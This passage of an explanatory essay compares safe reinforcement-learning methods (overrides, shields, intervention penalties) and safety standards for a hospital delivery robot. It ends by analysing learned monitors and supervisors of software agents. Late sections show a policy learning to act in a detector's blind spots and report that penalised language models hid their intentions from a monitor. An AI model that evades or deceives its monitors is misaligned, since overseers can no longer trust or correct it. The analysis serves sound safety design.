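| Smallest correction, simulation | 96% → 19% | 95% → 77% | 156 |

Without a penalty, agents trained under the last three overrides became heavily dependent on them. In the second row, for example, they docked in 92% of runs with the override and 34% without it. The penalty helped them dock without the override, but they still committed about 150 violations per run, as many as agents trained without any safety measure. The 80% success rate in the third row does not reflect these violations.

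The penalty may have worked so poorly because it was small. Agents lost at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit, but only 0.001 for each intervention. Those trained with a penalty under the simulation-based switching override needed the override on 108 steps per run, so they lost about 0.1 points per run, a tenth of what they gained by docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

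The larger deduction seems to have applied with the formula-based switching override too. Agents trained with this override but no penalty averaged −22.5 points in tests with the override on. The test scores included all deductions, and without those for speeding, no run could score much below −3, so the craft must have exceeded the limit on many steps while the override was on. In training with a penalty, each of these steps would have lost the agent at least 0.1 points, giving it a strong reason to slow down without the override's help. This override may have produced independent agents partly because it let violations through.

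Hamilton and colleagues offer another explanation. A switching override acts only at the last moment, so the agent sees more of the consequences of its own choices than it does with a smallest-correction override, which steers it away from the boundary earlier. Their agents succeeded sooner in training with smallest-correction overrides but generally scored better in the end with switching ones.

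The experiments also show that an on-policy algorithm can fail badly when it learns from the executed action. PPO agents trained this way to balance the pendulum always kept it up for the full 200 steps with the override on, but without the override the pendulum fell past the permitted angle after 65 steps on average. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained this way almost never succeeded, even with the override on.

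### Why the researchers rank reward design first

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that reward design generally matters more for training than safe exploration (here, learning under an override). In their experiments, adding a penalty made training more consistent and improved the results, but an override could not make up for a poorly designed reward. They rate a penalty without an override as the most effective way to train, but recommend using both when training itself has to be safe.

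This ranking follows from their definition of the most effective method as the one whose agents perform best with the override off. That is the right test for an engineer who plans to remove the override after training, but a hospital would leave it on. Averaged over the four overrides in two-dimensional docking, PPO agents trained with a penalty alone docked in 76% of runs with the override off, and those trained with both a penalty and an override docked in 73%. With the override on, the figures were 76% and 87%.

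The scoring also favoured the penalty. In tests, the researchers deducted points for speeding from every agent, including those that had never lost points for it in training. Among agents trained with the formula-based switching override and tested with it off, those trained without a penalty scored −18.3 and those trained with one scored 2.1. Yet the two groups docked about equally often, in 83% and 89% of runs. Nearly all of the gap in scores came from deductions that the first group had no chance to learn about. Deducting points for speeding is fair if speeding matters, but the scores are then a poor measure of which method teaches an agent to dock.

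The agents trained with a penalty alone still averaged 1.1 violations per run, so these results don't show that a penalty can replace an override in deployment. At the same rate per delivery, a robot making fifty deliveries a day would drive too fast for its distance from a person more than fifty times. The number of violations also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7.

The results for the other algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), are harder to use. SAC is off-policy and favours actions it has rarely tried. In two-dimensional docking it succeeded in fewer than 6% of runs, whatever the training method. Training with a penalty and no override reduced violations from 375 to 18 per run in one set of tests, but the craft usually ran out of time before docking. The researchers explain that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind. They conclude that on-policy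 algorithms benefit more from training under an override, but SAC hardly ever completed the task, so the comparison is weak support for that conclusion.

### Three overrides with the same safe set

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one, projecting it onto the nearest safe one, and masking unsafe actions in advance. All three methods used the same recoverable set, so none had an advantage in detecting danger.

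The agents had to balance a pendulum or hold a simulated drone at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it about. The researchers tested five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each: TD3, SAC, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and two versions of PPO, one for continuous commands and one for a list of actions.

In both tasks, agents without an override violated the safety constraints during training and kept violating them after their performance had settled, while agents with an override never violated them. This result was expected from the proof, because the researchers drew the disturbances from the range the overrides were designed to handle. It confirms that the overrides worked as designed, but the experiments did not test disturbances outside that range.

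On the drone task, random replacement earned the most reward on average and relied least on the override. This may not hold elsewhere, partly because the masking method for continuous commands could only permit a box centred on the middle of the full range, which probably excluded many safe commands. In a study of energy systems that Krasowski and colleagues cite, replacement with a failsafe controller did better than random replacement.

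The intervention rates are also not strictly comparable. For replacement and projection, the rate is the share of steps on which the override changed the action. For masking, it is based on how large a range of actions the mask permitted.

With both replacement and projection, agents trained with an intervention penalty earned more reward and needed fewer corrections than agents trained with the same override but no penalty. On average, they also earned more than agents that learned without an override. A fixed deduction for each intervention was enough to produce this gain.

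The benchmark shows that a penalty for violations can improve training under an override. It didn't include agents trained with only the penalty, so it doesn't show how a penalty compares with an override.

With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so the system still needed a backup plan or a failsafe controller. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

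### Drones that may take a small risk

Könighofer and colleagues compared using a penalty alone with using both a penalty and a shield. Their agents steered a simulated drone across a grid to deliver a package. The agents gained points for arriving and lost points for collisions, with a small deduction for every step.

In one demonstration, the drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone. The shield was designed on the assumption that the second drone was trying to hit the first. Without the shield, the agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, but only after many of them in training. With the shield, it never collided, and it reached about the same final reward in a fraction of the time. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it from the start.

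In the other demonstration, wind could push the drone into a building. In each cell of the grid, the wind had a 5% chance of moving the drone in one direction. The researchers trained one agent without a shield and three with shields that limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%.

The agent without a shield learned to fly the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With the 3% and 5% shields, the drone also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With the zero-risk shield, it flew around them. Stricter shields led to fewer collisions during training. The agents with the 3% and 5% shields learned faster and earned more reward than those with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

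The zero-risk shield reduced the reward because the drone had to take a longer route. The unshielded agent earned less than the agent under the 3% shield because training had not found the best unshielded policy. Any route that the drone can fly under the 3% shield is also open to it without a shield, so the best possible reward without a shield is at least as high.

The moderate shield's advantage here was therefore in learning, because it ruled out the riskiest routes and left the agent fewer bad options to try. That advantage might shrink with longer training or a better algorithm, but engineers have to use the policy that training finds. A shield can also make learning worse, as Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent understand its task.

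### A filter on a real drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their agents with the override on, because they assumed it would stay on in deployment. They used a simulated drone and a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The override was a filter that planned several steps ahead and made the smallest correction needed to keep the drone within its limits.

The researchers changed training in three ways, separately and in combination: they let the filter correct the agent's commands, added an intervention penalty to the reward, and started every run in a state from which the filter could find a safe path. For the third change, they drew starting states at random until the filter accepted one, because some states were outside the recoverable set.

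In the experiment on the real drone, the drone had to follow a set path that came close to the limits. A PPO agent trained without the filter or a penalty for violations followed the path poorly once the filter was on, because it had not learned to allow for the filter's corrections. An agent trained with the filter flew more smoothly and kept closer to the path. The researchers report that, across their experiments, their changes to training sped up learning, prevented violations during training and reduced *chattering*, in which an agent keeps pushing against a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back.

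For a robot that will always carry a supervisor, this evidence is more relevant than Hamilton and colleagues' tests with the override off. But the real-drone comparison used an agent with no safety training, so it does not show how the drone would have flown if the agent had first learned from a penalty for violations.

### Why new methods tend to win

Before designing their own study, Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce published comparisons from the original code. They found that many of these comparisons made the problem easier for the new, supposedly safer method. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

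Some studies let only the safe agents start in favourable states. A study could do this by accident if it used the filter to choose starting states for only one group. Some studies carefully tuned the learning settings for the new method but left the standard method at its defaults.

In other experiments, the simulation continued after a crash that would have ended the run in reality. The unprotected agent then had to learn what to do after crashing as well as how to do its task, while the protected agent never crashed. Hamilton and colleagues avoided this problem in their pendulum task by ending the run as soon as the pendulum tipped too far, so the unprotected agents did not also have to learn to swing it back up.

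Many papers also reported results from a single random seed, which lets researchers pick a lucky run. Hamilton and colleagues cite advice to use at least five seeds and used ten, but their tables suggest that even ten may be too few. They report four sets of PPO agents that learned two-dimensional docking without any safety measure, one set for each type of override. The override was off in training and testing, so its type should have made no difference, but the four sets docked in 47%, 37%, 27% and 20% of runs. Among agents trained with a penalty alone, the rate ranged from 68% to 93%.

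A difference of 20 percentage points between two training methods could therefore be due to chance. The advantage of agents trained with both measures, 87% against 76%, is smaller still, so it is in doubt. The main results are more reliable. The drop from 92% to 34% comes from testing the same agents with the override on and off, so differences between agents cannot explain it. The violation counts are also consistent across all four sets, at between 126 and 144 per run without a penalty and about one with it.

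The tables also suggest that some overrides did not work as intended. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with a penalty alone never triggered the formula-based switching override in 1,000 runs. With the override off, they averaged 0.9 violations per run, which an override that never intervened could not have prevented. Perhaps the override used a slightly different limit from the one the researchers used to count violations, or it had a fault. The tables don't show which, because the researchers counted interventions with the override on and violations with it off. Researchers who compare overrides should count violations in both conditions, even when there is a proof that none will occur.

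### From simulated drones to people

The tasks in these experiments are small. A pendulum has two state variables, and the simulated drone of Krasowski and colleagues has six. The researchers knew how each machine responded to commands, and the overrides received accurate information about its state.

Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably carry over to real machines, because a simple model with a disturbance term can stand in for a complicated machine. This works if the disturbance is small. In the drone task, it could change the drone's acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s² in each direction, a tenth of the deceleration the delivery robot's brakes can produce. A person in a corridor can stop, turn round or start walking within a second, and a model that covers all of this leaves the robot far fewer safe actions. An agent may then spend much of its training under the override's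 control, and the drone results don't show how well it would learn.

Tests on real machines are rare in the older literature. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 works on learning under an override with a hard guarantee and marked only about six as including physical experiments. Many of the others, including *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing* by Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023), used detailed simulators.

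None of the experiments described here included a person. People, unlike wind, respond to the machine. If a robot drives straight at someone who steps aside early enough, it may incur neither a collision penalty nor an intervention penalty. The robot would look safe by every measure in these studies, even though it had learned to make people get out of its way. An experiment for hospital corridors would have to record how often people changed course or stopped for the robot, as well as how often it braked for them.

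## Independent supervisors and learned supervisors

In these experiments, the supervisor detected danger using a formula or a short simulation. An engineer can check such a supervisor without understanding the neural network it monitors, which is the main reason safety engineers want the two to be independent. This advantage shrinks when nobody can express the danger as a rule, because the supervisor then has to learn to detect it and may fail in the same situations as the agent.

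### What independence saves

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, distinguish between making an AI system safe and using one safely. Engineers who rely on the system itself for safety have to show that it is as dependable as any other safety-critical software, and tests alone can't show that. A manufacturer that wants 95% confidence that its policy injures someone less than once in ten million hours would need about 30 million hours of driving without an injury, or more than three years with a thousand robots running day and night. Retraining the policy would restart the count. The alternative is to analyse the network from the inside, but Winther and Fredriksen consider formal verification of large networks impractical, and limiting developers to networks they can analyse would give up much of the benefit of AI.

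An independent safety function makes most of this work unnecessary. In one scenario, a machine already has a conventional controller and a separate safety function, as some nuclear power plants do. The engineers add a learning agent and a monitor that returns control to the old controller when the agent performs badly. They have to prove only that neither the agent nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function, not that the agent itself is safe. The agent can even keep learning during operation.

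The task is harder if the old controller was itself responsible for safety. The engineers then have to establish three claims:

1. The monitor notices when the machine leaves its permitted bounds, and hands over control before the machine becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can avoid harm from there.
3. Neither the agent nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

The proof about the recoverable set covers the first two claims but not the third, which concerns side effects. For instance, if the policy and the braking software share a processor, the policy might use so much computing time that the brakes respond late. Winther and Fredriksen think this arrangement can work when the machine changes state slowly enough for a timely handover.

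Their car example makes independence look easier than it is. They suggest that a cable under the road could keep a car in its lane, and that radar or lidar with simple rules could prevent collisions. But in the Tempe crash, the sensors located the pedestrian in time, and the system failed to predict her path. A simple rule could avoid prediction by braking for anyone who might step into the lane, but the car would then brake for people waiting at the kerb.

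Winther and Fredriksen also treat an agent that triggers the safety function too often as a problem of reliability rather than safety. This is reasonable only if the safety function hardly ever fails. Suppose the delivery robot's emergency brake fails once in every thousand uses. If the old controller triggers the brake once a month, the brake will fail about once in 83 years. If a learning agent triggers it fifty times a day, it will fail about 18 times a year.

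### Three patterns in the technical report

Most established standards for safety functions do not cover AI, and some forbid its use, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. The report recommends an architecture that tolerates failures over merely improving the AI component, and describes three patterns for such an architecture.

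An independent supervisor uses a monitor that switches to a back-up built without AI, either a simpler controller, as in the Simplex architecture, or a null action such as cutting the power. The monitor can check the agent's inputs to see whether the situation resembles those in training. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. For example, a delivery robot may have trained with fast-moving people and with nearby people, but never with someone who was both fast and close. If it met such a person, each measurement would be within its usual range, although the combination would be new. The monitor can instead check the agent's outputs, but for a moving machine it must also ensure that the machine can still reach a safe state.

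The second pattern confines the agent to a safe range of actions, as a barrier function does. The report calls this a safety cage and cautions that crude limits can make the AI component behave just like the limiter, which makes the AI component pointless. The separation rule has this effect on the delivery robot in a dense crowd.

In the third pattern, redundancy, several trained networks do the same job, and the system votes on their outputs or combines them. This helps only if the networks make different mistakes. The report therefore recommends varying, for instance, the teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. It also suggests using simulations to check that the networks don't fail from a common cause.

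The November 2022 draft, as Egawa and Mariani presented it, reserved redundancy for cases in which designers knew neither a suitable back-up nor safe limits. The published report lists the patterns as options that designers can combine or use alone. Treating redundancy as a last resort is easier to defend for a robot that could injure someone, because a back-up or a cage can come with a proof that holds whatever the network does, while several networks can agree and all be wrong.

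### Ladkin's criticism and the successor to the report

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to how TR 5469 describes AI systems. In a passage he quotes, a model contains knowledge that an algorithm uses, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin calls such a model an oracle. He argues that this description fits some systems but not adaptive control, in which a neural network adjusts the commands to a machine. NASA tested such a controller in the early 2000s on a modified F-15, partly so that a pilot could still fly normally after losing some of the aircraft's control surfaces. The controller outputs commands, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

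The delivery robot's policy resembles that flight controller more than an oracle, so the criticism matters here. But the published wording differs from the passage Ladkin quotes. In the published wording, the knowledge is in the trained parameters and the model computes an output from them, which is a reasonably good description of a neural network that steers a robot. The three patterns also don't depend on the disputed description. Ladkin himself would put any safety function between the controller and the actuators, which is where an override acts.

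His conclusion is stronger for agents that keep learning in operation. The example classification in TR 5469 allows online learning only where designers have separated the AI from the safety function sufficiently that it has no effect on that function. According to the report's introduction, this is because continued learning moves a system away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, but Ladkin notes that courts and other organisations treat such documents as guidance on good practice. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440, that will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry by the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. The ISO/IEC proposal for Part 2, also titled *Artificial intelligence*,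 describes that part as guidance. Part 3 will give examples.

ISO and IEC registered Part 1 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* as a project in May 2024. The work was still under way in spring 2026. Part 3 was a committee draft, and its voting and comment period closed on 11 April. A designer who wants to cite the specification in an argument for the robot's safety should check which parts are published and whether their wording has changed.

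### What a safety case can credit to the reward

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) defines an assurance case as a claim that a system has some property, supported by arguments and evidence. When the property is safety, engineers also call it a safety case. If the robot's reward includes a penalty for closeness, its designers will want to know how strongly that penalty supports the safety case.

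Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline a safety case for a learning agent. Habli works at the University of York and Bragg at MBDA, a missile manufacturer. Their top-level claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Four further claims support it:

- the system's present configuration is safe;
- it can change its behaviour safely as it learns;
- if it cannot, it can move safely to a fail-safe state;
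- it is safe in that state.

The choice of rewards and costs is relevant to the first two claims. Bragg and Habli warn that an overprotective choice can remove the benefit of learning, while a lenient one can greatly increase the risk. The evidence for all four claims is outside the scope of their paper, so the outline shows where the reward belongs in the argument but not how to prove that it works.

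The reward function is weak evidence that the robot is safe because it records what the designers wanted the robot to learn, which may differ from what it learned. Two robots with the same reward can behave differently, as the variation between random seeds showed. A safety case can instead cite tests of the trained policy, provided that the test conditions resemble the corridors where the robot will work and that nobody retrains the policy afterwards.

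The usage levels in TR 5469 suggest how to classify such evidence. Level C covers AI that is not part of a safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. Suppose the closeness penalty reduces emergency braking from fifty times a day to once a day, and the brake fails once in a thousand uses. Brake failures then fall from 18 a year to about one every three years, which the designers can report as extra protection.

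The designers can't call the trained caution extra if the robot is acceptable only because of it. Level C applies to AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the hospital tolerates one brake failure in two years, the robot meets that limit with the trained caution but exceeds it by a wide margin without it. The designers then have to justify the policy as a safety measure. That may be impossible at present, because according to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall mostly into its second or third technology class, and no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently for the third.

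Bragg and Habli also want the system to monitor leading indicators, which are signs that it is becoming less safe, instead of waiting for accidents. The supervisor's interventions are a good indicator. If it brakes once a day in March and ten times a day in April, the engineers should investigate even if nobody has been hurt. But Bragg and Habli expect the learning system to recognise when it can no longer operate safely, and a policy that is wrong about the danger may also be wrong about its own competence. An independent supervisor's interventions can be counted without relying on the policy's assessment.

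They also object that a system constrained never to do anything wrong might not learn what safety means. A child, for comparison, learns about hot surfaces by touching one. They suggest letting the agent make its mistakes in simulation, though they acknowledge that a simulator differs from the real environment. For the robot, this favours a policy that has experienced collisions in simulation before it works under a supervisor in the hospital.

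### When the supervisor has to learn

A distance rule can prevent the robot from hitting a patient, but it can't predict whether the robot will startle the patient. Ladkin would call this a vague question, because it often has no definite answer. He points out that a model can still answer vague questions accurately, but people can judge its accuracy only by experience and by comparing its answers with experts' answers and with outcomes.

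The hospital could train the supervisor, like the cost function, on videos that nurses have labelled. Each time the robot approaches someone, the supervisor's network estimates the probability that the robot is about to startle them, and the supervisor slows the robot down if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Under TR 5469, monitors can use AI, but designers should justify each one by its independence from the system it monitors. TR 5469 also warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence.

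The proof of the hard guarantee no longer applies, because it requires a monitor that never accepts an unsafe action. The designers can at best estimate how often the network misses a danger. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2% of dangers, they need to test it on 149 startling approaches without a miss. To show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 approaches without a miss. They can deliberately collect more of these rare events, as TR 5469 recommends for events with serious consequences. But the estimate is still reliable only if the dangers in the test resemble those the robot will cause at work.

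A lower threshold catches more dangers but also slows the robot unnecessarily more often. Suppose the robot would startle a patient on one approach in 200, and the detector catches 98% of these cases but also reacts to 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 approaches, it catches 49 of the 50 dangerous ones and slows the robot on almost 500 harmless ones. Ten unnecessary interventions for each useful one may be tolerable in a ward if they only slow the robot, but they would be harder to accept if each one stopped it until someone reset it.

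### What a miss rate of 2% is worth

If the robot would startle 1,000 patients a year without a supervisor, a detector that misses 2% of dangers should reduce the number to 20, assuming the detector's errors are unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

Suppose the designers tested the detector on 1,000 dangerous approaches. The patient was in plain view in 990 of them, and the detector missed 11 of those. Linen carts partly hid the patient in the other ten, and the detector missed nine. Its overall miss rate is 2%, but it is 90% when carts partly hide the patient.

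The share of dangers that it misses at work depends on where the robot causes them:

$$M=\sum_z P_\pi(z\mid \text{danger})\,m(z),$$

where $z$ is a type of situation, $m(z)$ the detector's miss rate in that situation, and $P_\pi(z\mid\text{danger})$ the share of the dangers under the policy π that arise there. The supervisor reduces harm by a factor of $1/M$.

| Share of the robot's dangers that arise behind carts | Dangers missed | Reduction in harm |
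|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the test | 2% | 50-fold |
| 10% | 10% | 10-fold |
| 50% | 46% | 2.2-fold |

The share can easily be higher than in the test even if the robot does nothing to avoid the detector. If the policy and the detector use the same camera, a patient behind a cart is hard for both to detect. A well-trained policy will have learned to slow down for patients in plain view, so most of its remaining mistakes occur where the camera's view is poor. As the policy improves, the detector therefore gets fewer but harder cases, and a miss rate measured on ordinary dangers becomes less informative.

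Adding a second detector of the same kind does not solve the problem. If two detectors each miss 2% of dangers and their errors are independent, both should miss only 0.04%. But if each misses 90% of the dangers behind carts, both will miss about 0.8% of the dangers in the test, twenty times as many, even if chance decides which of the dangers behind carts each one misses. A ceiling camera that can see over the carts would be more useful, even if it also missed 2% of dangers overall. This is why TR 5469 lists diverse sensors and not just several networks.

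### One detector for training and supervision

An intervention penalty can teach an agent to avoid unsafe actions on its own, and the hospital could use the learned detector to supply that penalty too. This works well if the supervisor recognises every danger. Suppose the robot gains 0.4 points by approaching without slowing down, but if the supervisor intervenes, it loses 0.5 points and doesn't get the 0.4. With such a supervisor, every dangerous approach loses the robot points, so the best policy avoids them all.

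A detector that misses 2% of dangers everywhere teaches almost the same lesson. On average, a dangerous approach earns

$$0.02\times 0.4-0.98\times 0.5=-0.48$$

points. The trouble comes from errors that are concentrated in one place. Behind the carts, where the detector misses 90%, the average is

$$0.9\times 0.4-0.1\times 0.5=+0.31.$$

The robot therefore learns to slow down for patients in plain view, but not when it is behind the carts. It may also start to choose routes that pass behind the carts. Each row of the next table gives the number of patients the robot would startle in a year.

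| How the robot behaves | Startled with the detector off | Startled with the detector on |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention penalty (990 dangers in view, 10 behind carts) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Penalty, same routes as before (10 behind carts) | 10 | 9 |
| Penalty, new routes behind carts (100 behind carts) | 100 | 90 |

On its old routes, the robot does less harm after training, with or without the detector. The detector now prevents only one case a year, but few remain to be prevented. Without the detector, the robot is ten times safer on the new routes than it was before training, but the complete system startles four and a half times as many patients as it did before. Engineers who test only the policy, or look only at the fall in interventions from 980 a year to 10, will conclude that training has worked.

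More generally, if a dangerous action gains $B$ points when it escapes notice and loses $P$ points when the detector catches it, it pays as long as

$$m>\frac{P}{B+P}.$$

With the robot's figures, training removes the dangers that the detector misses less than 56% of the time and leaves the others. With a penalty above 3.6 points, speeding behind the carts would also reduce the robot's expected reward. But no penalty can do this for a danger the detector never detects. A large penalty also punishes the robot for false alarms, so it might learn to stay away from patients whom the detector wrongly flags as nervous.

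In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported a similar effect in language models that write out their reasoning. They found that penalising reasoning flagged by a monitor could teach a model to hide its intentions while it kept misbehaving.

One remedy is to train with one detector and supervise with another. Training then pushes the robot towards the first detector's blind spots, where the second may still work. This helps only if the two have different weaknesses, so they should not share a camera or a set of labelled videos. The designers could instead keep the learned detector out of training. Its miss rate would then be more likely to stay near 2%, but training would not discourage the robot from startling patients in plain view, and the hospital would depend on the detector for all 1,000 cases a year.

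In either case, someone has to test the detector again on the trained robot's behaviour. Nurses could review a random sample of the approaches that the detector let through. If the robot makes 20,000 approaches a year and 90 of them startle someone without triggering the detector, a sample of 1,000 would include four or five. That would be enough to draw attention to the carts, whereas reviewing only the detector's alarms would not.

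### Agents that act through software

Some language-model agents act by running commands, editing files or using websites. If their owners can specify which actions are forbidden, a program can check each action before it takes effect, much as a shield checks a motor command.

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, is a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers a check, the conditions to test, and the response if they hold. For example, before an agent deletes a file, a rule might check whether the file is outside the project folder and, if so, require the user's permission. In the researchers' experiments, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by embodied agents (those controlling a body such as a robot's). It also made self-driving cars comply with the rules in every case, and the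 checks took only milliseconds.

These results depend on who writes the rules, because the program can't stop a hazard that no rule covers, however accurately it enforces the rules it has. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them, the rules caught 71% of the hazards for embodied agents and 87% of the risky code, and kept the cars from breaking the law in five out of eight scenarios. With 29% of hazards missed, harm falls by a factor of about 3.4, even if the agent's dangers resemble those in the test.

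ShieldAgent, by Chen, Kang and Li (2025), moves further towards a learned supervisor. It extracts rules from policy documents, selects those that apply to an agent's actions, and uses a language model and executable code to check whether the actions comply. The researchers built a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs of instructions and action sequences from six web environments. They report that ShieldAgent found 90.1% of violations and, across this and three existing benchmarks, outperformed earlier methods by 11.3% on average. Catching 90% of violations would reduce harm about ten-fold if the missed violations were unrelated to the agent's behaviour. But if the supervisor and the agent use similar language models, the same misleading web page may cause both to make mistakes.

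A supervisor that checks actions one at a time can also miss harm that arises from a sequence. Suppose an agent in the hospital's office is allowed to read patient records, compress files and send messages to outside suppliers. Together, these actions can leak a patient's record. To prevent this, the supervisor has to track whether the agent has read a record and, if so, block outgoing messages that might contain it. In the terms used for the corridor, the state has to include the agent's history.

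A learned monitor can look for harmful sequences of actions that nobody has anticipated, but long tasks give it more chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of actions, it has a 95% chance of interrupting a harmless task of 300 actions at least once. The owner then needs a safe way to stop the agent. A delivery robot can usually stand still, but an agent that stops halfway through updating a medication database may leave some patients with the old dose and some with the new one. The database agent's fallback has to restore the earlier version or finish the update, and engineers have to test it as carefully as a robot's brakes.
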